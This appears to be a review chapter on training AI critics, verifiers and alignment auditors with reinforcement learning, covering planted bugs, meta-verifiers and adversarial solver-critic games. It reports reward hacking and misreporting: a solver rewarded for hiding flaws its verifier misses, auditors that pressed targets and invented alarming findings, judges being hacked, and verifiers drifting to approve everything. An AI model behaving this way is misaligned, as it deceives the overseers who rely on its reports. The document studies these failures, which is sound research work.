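| No verdict: try some unusual inputs | 0 | 0 | Possibly 1 | 0 |
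| Correct: no flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting flaws favours the second critique, which is mostly false. Rewarding the verdict gives the first three critiques the same score, although the third is right by accident. Rewarding the revision can favour vague advice from a critic that can't tell whether the program works. The last design ranks the real finding first, but somebody has to confirm every flaw, and a critic does better to report nothing whenever it is less than 50% sure.

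### Planted bugs and invented ones

The first critics learned by imitation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models on human-written critiques of short summaries. Readers who saw the best model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers who worked alone. Readers might have accepted some false flaws too easily, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The share of their critiques that were valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without).

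Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to detect that an answer was flawed with its ability to describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew. A critic might therefore detect many flaws that it fails to describe, and imitation gives it no particular incentive to describe them.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Contractors first planted a subtle bug in the code and described it as if they had caught it in a review. In one case, a function that should have made *n* separate lists returned *n* references to the same list, so editing one would change them all. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the edited code. A reward model learned to predict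 the rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The planted bugs made the critiques easier to rate. It is hard to confirm an obscure claim about unfamiliar code, and harder to notice what a critique has left out, but a contractor who already knows about one serious bug can check whether a critique mentions it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to raters agreeing less often about unedited code.

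However, planted bugs aren't typical of models' mistakes. They were harder for people to spot and more severe on average than the real ChatGPT errors that raters had caught earlier. CriticGPT's training still carried over to those real errors to some extent. On code containing them, contractors preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time.

Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but also more likely to include a trivial or invented problem. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance after training by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest score, which combined its reward-model score with a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced more complete critiques with more false claims. They didn't know which balance would be best for training a solver, because finding out would have required a separate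 training run for each setting. People who edited CriticGPT's comments invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real ones.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to compare two answers to a request, critique them and choose the better one. At first, part of the reward was the share of a human expert's points that the verifier also made, with no penalty for false claims. The verifier learned to write far too many critiques, which raised this share but made it worse on benchmarks. The researchers switched to an F1 score, which also falls if many of the verifier's points don't match the expert's. After long training, the verifier began repeating the same critique, so they told the model that calculated the score to check for repetition.

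Once people use a critic's comments, a false alarm also costs them time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. They want it to report the findings that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and the trust lost to a false alarm does as much harm as losing ten more minutes. A comment that is right with probability *p* has an expected value of 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) minutes, which is positive if *p* is above about 21%. But if fixing a typo saves only two minutes, a comment about it isn't worth making even when it is certainly right.

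Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss slightly more bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. For a verifier that supplies training rewards, they instead prioritize catching as many errors as possible. This fits the argument that false acceptances do more damage in training than false rejections. But they warn that a solver trained heavily against such a verifier could become overly cautious, and they recommend against using the same verifier for both code review and training.

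After deployment, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and to 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. These responses provide a kind of confirmation that training labels can't, because the author had to decide that the problem was worth fixing. The evidence is still imperfect, because an author may follow a mistaken comment and the percentages don't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

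### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reward for correct verdicts needs only one label per answer. For their critic, Kenton and colleagues tried both this reward and the reward for leading a judge to the right verdict. The weakness of rewarding correct verdicts is that there are so few possible verdicts that a verifier can often guess the right one. A verifier that chooses between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, while a solver is unlikely to guess the answer to a hard mathematics problem.

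Wang, Wang and colleagues found that when models solved mathematics problems, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. When the same kinds of model compared pairs of answers, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a human expert's, so some of these critiques may have made valid points that the expert left out.

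Training a verifier on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), led by Alibaba's Qwen team, split experts' explanations into separate reasons and counted how many a verifier also gave. In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The first answer leaves out the name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly preferred the second answer, but praised it for its emojis and for describing itself as "Under 100 Characters". It gave none of the experts' four reasons, while the larger o3 made the same choice and gave three of them.

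The researchers then trained a verifier in two ways. Before training, it gave 25% of the reasons that the experts gave. When it was rewarded for the verdict alone, that share fell to 21%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Finding specific evidence is difficult and did little to raise the reward, so the verifier learned to reach verdicts without it.

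In the second version, the researchers multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a verifier that failed completely at either earned nothing. The verifier then gave 37% of the experts' reasons, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also improved. A 14-billion-parameter verifier averaged 82.9% across two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% after training on verdicts alone. Both parts of the reward were necessary, because a verifier rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

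The improvement in reasons barely carried over to creative writing, where the verifier gave 24% of the experts' reasons before training and 25% after. Training on verdicts alone reduced the figure to 17%. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. But when only verdicts were rewarded, the reasons could get worse without any pretence by the model.

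Making the verifier locate the flaw also discourages guessing. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier that labels every step of a proof as correct or incorrect. If the proof contains an error, the main part of the reward is the share of correct steps the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. When two of ten steps are wrong, giving all ten the same label earns 0, because one of the shares is 0. Flagging both wrong steps and two correct ones earns 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If the proof has no errors, the verifier earns this part of the reward only by labelling every step correct.

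The verifier in *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) checks whether an image fits a description and draws a box around each flaw. A program can then calculate the reward by a fixed rule, without a model to interpret a written explanation. Both methods depend on someone knowing where the flaws are. They also can't show that a verifier has understood a flaw, since it could flag the right step for the wrong reason.

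### Advice that improves the answer

A critique is useful if it helps the solver correct its answer, so an obvious approach is to reward the critic when the revised answer is right. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested three versions of this reward. A frozen solver answered a grade-school mathematics problem, the critic commented, and the solver tried again.

The first version rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was correct. The second subtracted 1 from that reward if the original answer was already correct. Both made the critic too conservative. It learned to protect right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The two versions may have failed in the same way because the critic can't change the original answer, so both rank critiques of the same answer in the same order.

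The third version gave the critic a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive, so the solver corrected more wrong answers but also abandoned too many right ones. Under each reward, the critic became better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

Such a reward gives the critic only indirect feedback on its verdicts. If the critic tells the solver to recheck its arithmetic, the solver may find an error, and the critic then earns the reward even if it hadn't known that the answer was wrong.

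Xi and colleagues therefore trained their critic in two stages. The first rewarded only correct verdicts. The second rewarded correct revisions, with a smaller reward for verdicts and a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The table gives results on the MATH competition problems for a solver and a critic with 3 billion parameters each.

| Critic's training | Solver's accuracy after revision | Critic's verdicts that were correct |
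|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Reward for revisions (best earlier method) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Two stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Two stages, but nothing to preserve verdicts in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |

The critic's verdicts improved much more than the solver's answers, partly because recognising an error doesn't give the solver the skill to correct it. When an outside check identified the wrong answers for the models, the solver's accuracy with the two-stage critic rose from 48.6% to 53.3%, so mistaken verdicts were still lowering its accuracy by almost five points.

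Even with the combined rewards, a critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Xi and colleagues had the critic judge each step as well as the final answer, but rewarded its verdict only for being right about the answer as a whole. A critic that invented an error in a wrong answer could still earn that reward, and a capable solver might then correct the real error on its own.

Criticism can also fail because the solver responds to it badly. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Max's accuracy on biology questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8% after it received feedback on its answers. They trained smaller solvers with separate rewards for correcting a wrong answer and for keeping a right one, and a large penalty for abandoning a right one. Rewarding only the final answer produced little improvement, because it could encourage helpful and harmful changes at the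 same time.

### Checking the reported flaws

The remaining option is to reward only confirmed flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek automated this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to compare with a known answer.

They first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, and the verifier's reward was

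R(score) = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

as long as it used the required format.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. Suppose a proof shows that *x* + 1/*x* ≥ 2 for every positive *x* by multiplying both sides by *x* and rearranging to get (*x* − 1)² ≥ 0. An expert gives it 0.5 because it doesn't explain why the multiplication preserves the direction of the inequality. The verifier also gives it 0.5, but lists as a problem that the proof divides by *x* − 1, which might be zero. The proof never divides by *x* − 1, but the verifier still receives the full reward of 1.

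Shao and colleagues added a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians rated a set of these analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are false. Otherwise, it gets 0.5 if some of the flaws are false, if it misdescribes something, or if its score doesn't fit the flaws it found, and 1 if it has none of these problems. The verifier's new reward was the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.

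For the proof above, an accurate meta-verifier would produce these rewards:

| Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0.5 and names the missing explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0.5 and cites the division that isn't there | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores it 0.5 and cites both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 1 and reports no flaws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
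| Scores it 0 and names only the missing explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The meta-verifier doesn't look for flaws that the verifier missed, and it is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no errors even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score reward discourages the verifier from failing to report errors, so the design needs both parts. If a proof has a fatal error, a verifier that reports nothing and scores the proof 1 earns 0 × 1 = 0. If the proof has only a small gap, however, the verifier earns more by overlooking it than by giving the right score for an invented reason.

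With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these ratings and had also supplied the training reward, so the verifier may have learned partly to write what the meta-verifier accepts. New ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence that the verifier invented fewer flaws.

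The method also depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Shao and colleagues say they are, and that models learn to confirm them from fewer examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues had less success on general requests. When they asked models whether 49 critiques were correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49%. Accuracy rose to 92% and 86% when the models instead compared the main points of each critique with a human expert's. Shao and colleagues may have had more success partly because they trained their meta-verifier for the task, and partly because a gap in a proof is more definite than a weakness in a letter of sympathy, where people may disagree about what counts as a flaw.

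Human critiques are expensive, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. When they froze this model, its accuracy declined as the verifier's critiques changed during training. It stayed accurate when they kept updating it on new critiques that they could compare with human ones. A meta-verifier probably needs similar updates, because a frozen one, like a frozen judge, would have to score outputs that change during training.

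### Rewarding a solver for admitting its errors

Shao and colleagues next trained a solver to write proofs, using the verifier's score as its reward. They noticed that when the solver evaluated its own proof, it often declared the proof correct even though the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore had the solver write an evaluation after each proof and changed the reward to

R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (reward for the self-evaluation)

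The reward for the self-evaluation is again a product of two factors, how close the solver's score for its own proof is to the verifier's and a rating of whether the flaws the solver reports are real.

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the solver earns 0.24 for reporting the fatal flaw and 0 for claiming the proof is perfect. If the verifier gives the proof 0.5, the solver earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 for assessing it accurately and 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 for claiming it is perfect. A correct proof that the solver recognises as correct earns 1, so the solver can't gain by writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many flaws as possible before it finishes.

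But honesty here is measured against the verifier's score, not the truth. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, giving the proof a score of 1. A solver that doesn't mention the flaw earns the full reward of 1, while one that admits it and gives itself 0 earns only 0.76. Training therefore encourages the solver to admit flaws that the verifier can find and discourages it from revealing any others.

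This makes it important to keep improving the verifier as the solver improves. Each new generation of proofs needs new labels, and mathematicians take longer to check them as the errors become subtler. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses a proof many times independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
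3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that survives checking, the label is 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or ask an expert.

Repetition can make a weak verifier much more sensitive. If it detects a subtle flaw only one time in 20, then 64 independent attempts have about a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. The meta-verifier is meant to remove the false alarms that so many attempts would otherwise produce. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

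Repeated attempts by the same model aren't independent, though. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, it will miss the error in all 64 attempts. The procedure will then label the faulty proof as perfect, and the next verifier will learn from that label. Occasional checks by mathematicians would help only if the mathematicians looked for flaws themselves and didn't just review the ones the verifier reported.

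The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It reached these scores by checking each candidate proof 64 times and repeatedly revising the best ones. Mathematicians confirmed the results, so the rewards had taught the solver to write valid proofs, not just proofs its verifier would accept. Newer models have since scored higher.

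Later work has kept the basic idea. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained with a meta-verifier, which compares the verifier's analysis with an expert's. This comparison should make the reward more reliable if Wang, Wang and colleagues' results also hold for proofs. The trained verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If each check independently has a 30% chance of detecting a flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight will detect it. But if each check also has a 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof, the eight together reject about a third of valid proofs.

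### Auditors that invented alarming findings

A critic can also examine another model's behaviour instead of a single answer. Before releasing a model, developers increasingly have an automated *auditor* talk to it in many scenarios and look for signs of unwanted behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained such an auditor at Anthropic, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5.

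They first had the auditor investigate ordinary production models and rewarded it according to how concerning its findings were. This is close to rewarding the number of flaws reported, and it failed in a similar way. The auditor learned to produce alarming findings by pressing the model it was auditing to confess.

For the second reward, Rosu and Wang planted a hidden behaviour in the target model's instructions, so that the auditor had something definite to find, and made the reward all-or-nothing. The auditor trained this way became aggressive and manipulative, and learned to state conclusions that its investigation hadn't established. Planting a flaw evidently isn't enough to prevent reward hacking if the auditor can earn the reward without good evidence.

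Two changes worked better. First, a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and the auditor's reward depended on the comparison. Second, the best version also used harmless targets, with no planted behaviour, for half of the training. If every target hides something, an auditor is never wrong to raise an alarm, so training doesn't teach it when not to. Rosu and Wang found that the harmless targets were necessary to keep false alarms rare.

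The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. It mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses. Its conversations also became more realistic, even though the reward didn't measure realism separately. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6.

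Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to hack a judge that compared two attempts, so such comparisons aren't a reliable defence in every setting. They may have worked better for Rosu and Wang because the behaviours were planted and the targets were harmless, but Rosu and Wang don't isolate the reason.

The auditor's skill also carried over to harder targets whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning instead of written instructions. Researchers had again chosen the behaviours, so they knew what the auditor should find. Nobody has a list of hidden behaviours for a new model, so people would have to check each alarming finding themselves. A report with no alarming findings could mean either that the model is harmless or that the auditor missed something.

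## Training solver and critic together

A solver trained against a frozen critic learns what that critic misses. DeepSeekMath-V2 dealt with this by improving its verifier and solver in alternating rounds. Other researchers update both models every few steps, mainly to make the solver better at mathematics and code. Most of them still use known answers in the reward, so their critics only supplement ground truth.

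### The resemblance to generative adversarial networks

Much of this work borrows from the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, produces images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

A discriminator's output changes smoothly as a pixel gets brighter or darker, so training can calculate how to adjust every pixel and pass that information back to the generator. This normally doesn't work for text, because a language model samples one token after another, and a token can't be adjusted by a small amount. The solver therefore has to learn by reinforcement learning, from rewards for the answers it writes.

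*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a kind of language model that, unusually, can learn directly from the critic's gradients. When the critic was frozen, the solver soon learned to produce wrong outputs that the critic scored highly. Between steps 250 and 1,500, the critic's score for the training batch rose from about 3, which already means about 95% confidence, to over 80, while the true success rate on the same batch fell from 78% to 0%. A better frozen critic didn't prevent this, so the critic had to keep learning from the solver's new outputs.

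Solver-critic training also differs from GANs in that a program can compare the solver's answer to a mathematics problem with the known correct answer, whereas a GAN's discriminator can only score how real an image looks. This comparison provides some indirect check on the critic's objections. It is indirect because a wrong answer shows that the solution contains an error somewhere, but doesn't show whether the critic has found it.

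In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a solver and a critic together without a verifier. The critic sees an expert's answer and the solver's answer to the same question, and earns a reward for identifying the expert's. The solver earns a reward when the critic chooses wrongly. On general mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter solver trained this way was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative that learned from the same expert answers without a verifier.

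As a solver trained against expert answers improves, its critic's feedback becomes less useful. If all eight of the solver's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic that has to choose between them can only guess. About four answers then earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0, and training reinforces the first four even though they are no better than the rest. Cai and colleagues therefore let the critic declare a tie, which gives both players a fixed partial reward. If all eight comparisons are ties, the solver's answers all get the same reward and training leaves it unchanged.

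### Scoring reasoning in slices

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, combined a GAN-style critic with known answers. They found that the critic was unreliable when it judged a whole chain of reasoning, which is often thousands of tokens long. So they cut the chain at natural breaks and merged neighbouring pieces into slices, ending each slice when a new thought began or it reached 320 tokens. The critic, called the discriminator, writes a brief analysis of each slice and passes or fails it.

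One slice contained the claim that every multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares. The critic rejected the slice and gave 4 as a counterexample, because the only way to write 4 as a difference of squares is 2² − 0², and 0 is not positive.

The solver earns 1 for a correct final answer, plus the share of slices that pass. A correct answer with six of ten slices passed earns 1.6, and a wrong answer with nine passed earns 0.9. This makes the reward *denser*, meaning it carries more information about each attempt. If all of the solver's answers to a hard problem are wrong, it learns nothing from a reward for the final answer alone, but the slice scores can still favour the better attempts.

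The critic's reward also has two parts. The first is the standard GAN reward for telling the solver's slices from slices of reference solutions. For one slice of each kind, it is

ln(probability that the reference slice is real) + ln(1 − probability that the solver's slice is real).

A critic that is right about both with 90% confidence scores −0.21, and one that always answers 50% scores −1.39. The second part has half the weight and measures how often the slice verdicts match whether the final answer is correct.

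Neither part measures whether a given slice contains an error. If only the seventh of ten slices is faulty and it makes the final answer wrong, a critic that fails all ten slices agrees with the outcome ten times. A critic that correctly fails only the seventh agrees once. The critic's ability to locate errors must therefore come largely from earlier fine-tuning, in which Liu, Ye and colleagues trained it on slice verdicts by OpenAI's o4-mini.

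Training with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 54.0% to 61.3%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with a critic of its own size, improved from 43.7% to 53.7%. The starting scores are from before any of this training. Liu, Ye and colleagues also tested the components of the method separately on the Qwen model.

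| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward for final answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Also an ordinary frozen critic | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| Also a frozen critic fine-tuned to judge slices | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| The same critic, updated with the agreement reward | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| The same critic, updated with the GAN reward | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| The same critic, updated with both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

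Of the 7.3-point gain on AIME 2024, 2.3 points come from ordinary reinforcement learning, 2.3 from adding slice scores from a frozen critic, and 2.7 from updating the critic. On a 30-problem exam, 2.7 points is less than one problem. Liu, Ye and colleagues give no such breakdown for the Llama model, so its 10.0-point gain may come from a similar mix.

Extra computing time probably explains little of this. Training took 19 hours with the critic and 16 hours without it. The difference is small because each of the critic's responses was cut off at 128 tokens. Without that limit, training took 43 hours and the solver did no better.

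But besides being able to follow the solver, the updated critic had trained for 400 more steps than the frozen one, in which it learned to recognise the reference solutions. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning in the training data, so the solver may have gained partly by imitating a stronger model. A side experiment makes this plausible. When the critic's task was to recognise reasoning by Google's Gemini, training against it made the solver's reasoning so similar to Gemini's that experts could tell the two apart only 55.9% of the time, down from 82.3%.

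To separate these explanations, researchers could train a second critic for just as long, on the same reference solutions and on slices saved from the original solver, then compare solvers trained with each critic. If the critic that learned from the current solver's work still produced a better solver, the likely reason would be that it kept up as the solver changed.

### Equal numbers of samples

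*V1* (2026) describes training one 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs. A version that practised scoring programs it was currently writing did better on all three coding benchmarks than one that practised on programs the original model had written before training.

Both training methods also used eight samples per problem. Ordinary training used eight attempts, while joint training used four attempts and four verdicts. The jointly trained model still scored higher when given a single attempt at each problem, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 on CodeContests.

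Learning to check programs seems to have made the model better at writing them, because the two roles share parameters. Neither an opponent nor a denser reward can explain the improvement, since the solver's reward depended only on whether its programs passed the tests.

### Judging steps without step labels

The verifier in *RL Tango* (2025) judges every step of a solution, but its training data contain no labels for steps. It receives a reward of 1 if its overall verdict is correct, plus up to 0.8 for using the required format. The solver, a separate model, receives a reward for a correct final answer. It also gains or loses 1/K for each of its K steps, depending on the verifier's judgment. The weight on these step rewards falls from 10% to 0.1% during training, which reduces how much reward the solver can get by exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

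The verifier became fairly good at locating errors. It was tested on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the mistakes. Its F1 score was 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size and family. But in the Qwen team's experiment on general requests, rewarding only verdicts had made a verifier's reasons worse. In mathematics, it may be harder to reach the right verdict without finding the error.

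After 200 updates, the jointly trained solver averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 37.0% for a solver trained on final answers alone. Its score on AIME 2025 doubled, but only from three problems to six. Joint training used more computation because the verifier read every solution and was updated too. However, the jointly trained solver took only 60 updates to match the other solver's result after 200, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

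The researchers tested a frozen verifier only on a toy task, in which 1.5-billion-parameter models had to join the last letters of several words. The frozen verifier's step judgments were inaccurate, and the solver ended up worse than with no verifier, so a denser reward evidently doesn't help if it is wrong. But the result doesn't show whether the verifier had to learn alongside the solver or just had to be competent. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) has the same ambiguity, because freezing the verifier lowered the solver's results on all five benchmarks but also left the verifier no better than the original model.

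### Planting errors for a critic to find

Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky solver wrote whole wrong solutions. In *SPC* (self-play critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had a sneaky model corrupt a single step. For example, it might change the correct step "*x*² = 9, so *x* is 3 or −3" to "*x*² = 9, so *x* is 3". The critic reads the solution up to and including that step and decides whether the step is right.

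To check that a planted error matters, a third model repeatedly completes the solution from both the original step and the altered one. The error counts only if the original step leads to the correct answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. If the critic catches the error, it gets +1 and the sneaky model gets −1; if it misses, the rewards are reversed. The sneaky model also loses when its change does no harm. The critic is shown correct steps too, so it can't win by always objecting.

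The game itself needs no human labels, but both players first learned from PRM800K, a large set of steps that people had marked as right or wrong. The critic's average score on ProcessBench then rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of the game and to 77.7% after two.

Most of that improvement, 6.0 of the 6.9 points, came in the first round, when the errors were from a sneaky model that had not yet learned anything from the game. Its later adaptation therefore accounts for at most 0.9 points. The planted errors seem to have helped mainly as an easy source of labelled examples.

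Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the critic at answer time rather than to train a solver. The solver rewrote any step the critic rejected, up to five times. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH problems from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five answers reached 82.0% without a critic, so extra computation could explain most of that gain. Combining the critic with majority voting gave 85.2%.

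In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a critic in a similar game and then used its step scores to train a solver, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The solver reached 80.0% on MATH problems when its reward depended on final answers alone, 83.0% with step scores from the strongest earlier method, which doesn't use an opponent, and 86.8% with step scores from their critic. Scoring each step therefore accounts for about 3 points of the 6.8-point gain. The other 3.8 came from a better critic, but the two critics learned from different data, so the critic may not have been better because its opponent adapted. A critic trained on errors from a frozen sneaky model would have been a better comparison.

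Juneja and colleagues' critic often missed errors where a theorem was applied even though its conditions didn't hold. They suspect that their sneaky model seldom managed to plant such errors.

### Objections that can be checked directly

A critic's objection is more useful for training if something other than the final answer can confirm it. In *RLAC* (2025), the solver writes a short biography, and the critic names the claim most likely to be wrong. A checker looks the claim up in Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the solver earns 0. Otherwise, the solver earns 1. For code, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail.

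A critic that can reliably find the check a text is most likely to fail can replace a long list of checks with that one, because a text that passes it passes all the others. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with a critic, 88.9% of the facts in its eight-sentence biographies were correct. An existing method that checks every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. The critic's main benefit was therefore the reduction in checks, since accuracy rose by only 2.2 percentage points, though these figures leave out the computation needed to run the critic.

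In this method, the critic is a real opponent, and it can't win with a false objection. The researchers also found that a critic that kept learning was more effective than a fixed one. But the method requires a reliable checker, and there usually isn't one for research reports or long proofs.

### How joint training fails

Training can stall if one player becomes much stronger than the other. After the first round in *SPC*, the new sneaky model fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on data from that match, its score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, possibly because it overfitted to easy cases. They then matched the new sneaky model against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and training on that data gave the critic its 77.7% score. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, a critic with no word limit won almost every time,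 which caused a similar problem.

A lopsided set of examples can also have this effect, even without a stronger opponent. In *RL Tango*, most of the solver's answers were wrong at first, so the verifier quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time, which was nearly always right. *RL Tango* prevents this by giving more weight to the rarer correct answers. If nine in ten answers are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

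The players can also cycle through the same strategies, as Irving and colleagues feared debaters might. If the sneaky model switches from arithmetic errors to leaving out cases, a critic that has learned to catch arithmetic errors may lose that ability, and the sneaky model can then switch back.

A simple game shows how this happens. One player controls a number *x* and wants the product *xy* to be large. The other controls *y* and wants the product to be small. The game is in balance when both numbers are zero. If both players keep taking small steps in whatever direction currently helps them, they spiral away from that point. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step.

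Juneja and colleagues used an update rule that counts the current direction twice and subtracts the previous one, which turns the outward spiral into an inward one. They also rewarded both players for keeping their outputs varied. Solvers guided by their critic averaged 85.2% with both measures and 78.4% with neither. This shows that the measures helped, but they may not have done so by stopping the cycling. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of convergence doesn't guarantee that real networks will reach the equilibrium in training.

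Another remedy is to keep old opponents. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models wrote programs that fight one another in the game Core War. Cases in which program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A fell by 77% when each new program had to face as many as ten earlier opponents instead of only the latest. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that many old opponents are too weak to teach a player much, so some methods choose mainly the ones that still win. Juneja and colleagues mixed in errors from earlier versions of their sneaky model, and Cai and colleagues kept all past answers for the critic to practise on.

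If one model is both solver and critic, it can raise its reward by making its own job easier. *V1* reports that its model could start writing empty programs, because it earned a reward for recognising them as wrong. The paper prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. The model could also score every program 0.5 to avoid ever being badly wrong, so the paper gives no reward for scores more than 0.2 from the truth.

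*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the solver's reward came from the model's own verdicts. That reward could rise because the answers improved or because the model judged them more leniently. In the simplest version, the model drifted towards approving everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps.

### Critics that learn surface cues

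A critic can also succeed at its task without learning anything useful. *TraceForge* (Yan Wang, October 2026) describes training a generator to write the reasoning behind an answer in the style of a particular family of models, while a critic learned to tell this reasoning from the family's own. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts and "gave the generator nothing to learn from", although Yan Wang had assumed that a small critic could judge a larger generator.

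The critic still did well on examples it hadn't seen, so the usual test for overfitting showed no problem. If a generator starts every paragraph the same way, for example, that habit will appear in new examples too. A critic that relies on it can give every attempt the same low score, so the generator can't learn from the scores which attempt was better.

Yan Wang then used critics at least as large as the generator. After five rounds of joint training, a separate judge model rated the authenticity of the generated reasoning at 0.68, compared with 0.66 for real reasoning. When the critic chose the best of four attempts, the rating rose to 0.82. Generated reasoning can't be more authentic than real reasoning, so the larger critic was probably also selecting for surface features that the judge happened to favor. Neither the critic nor the judge checked whether the reasoning was correct.

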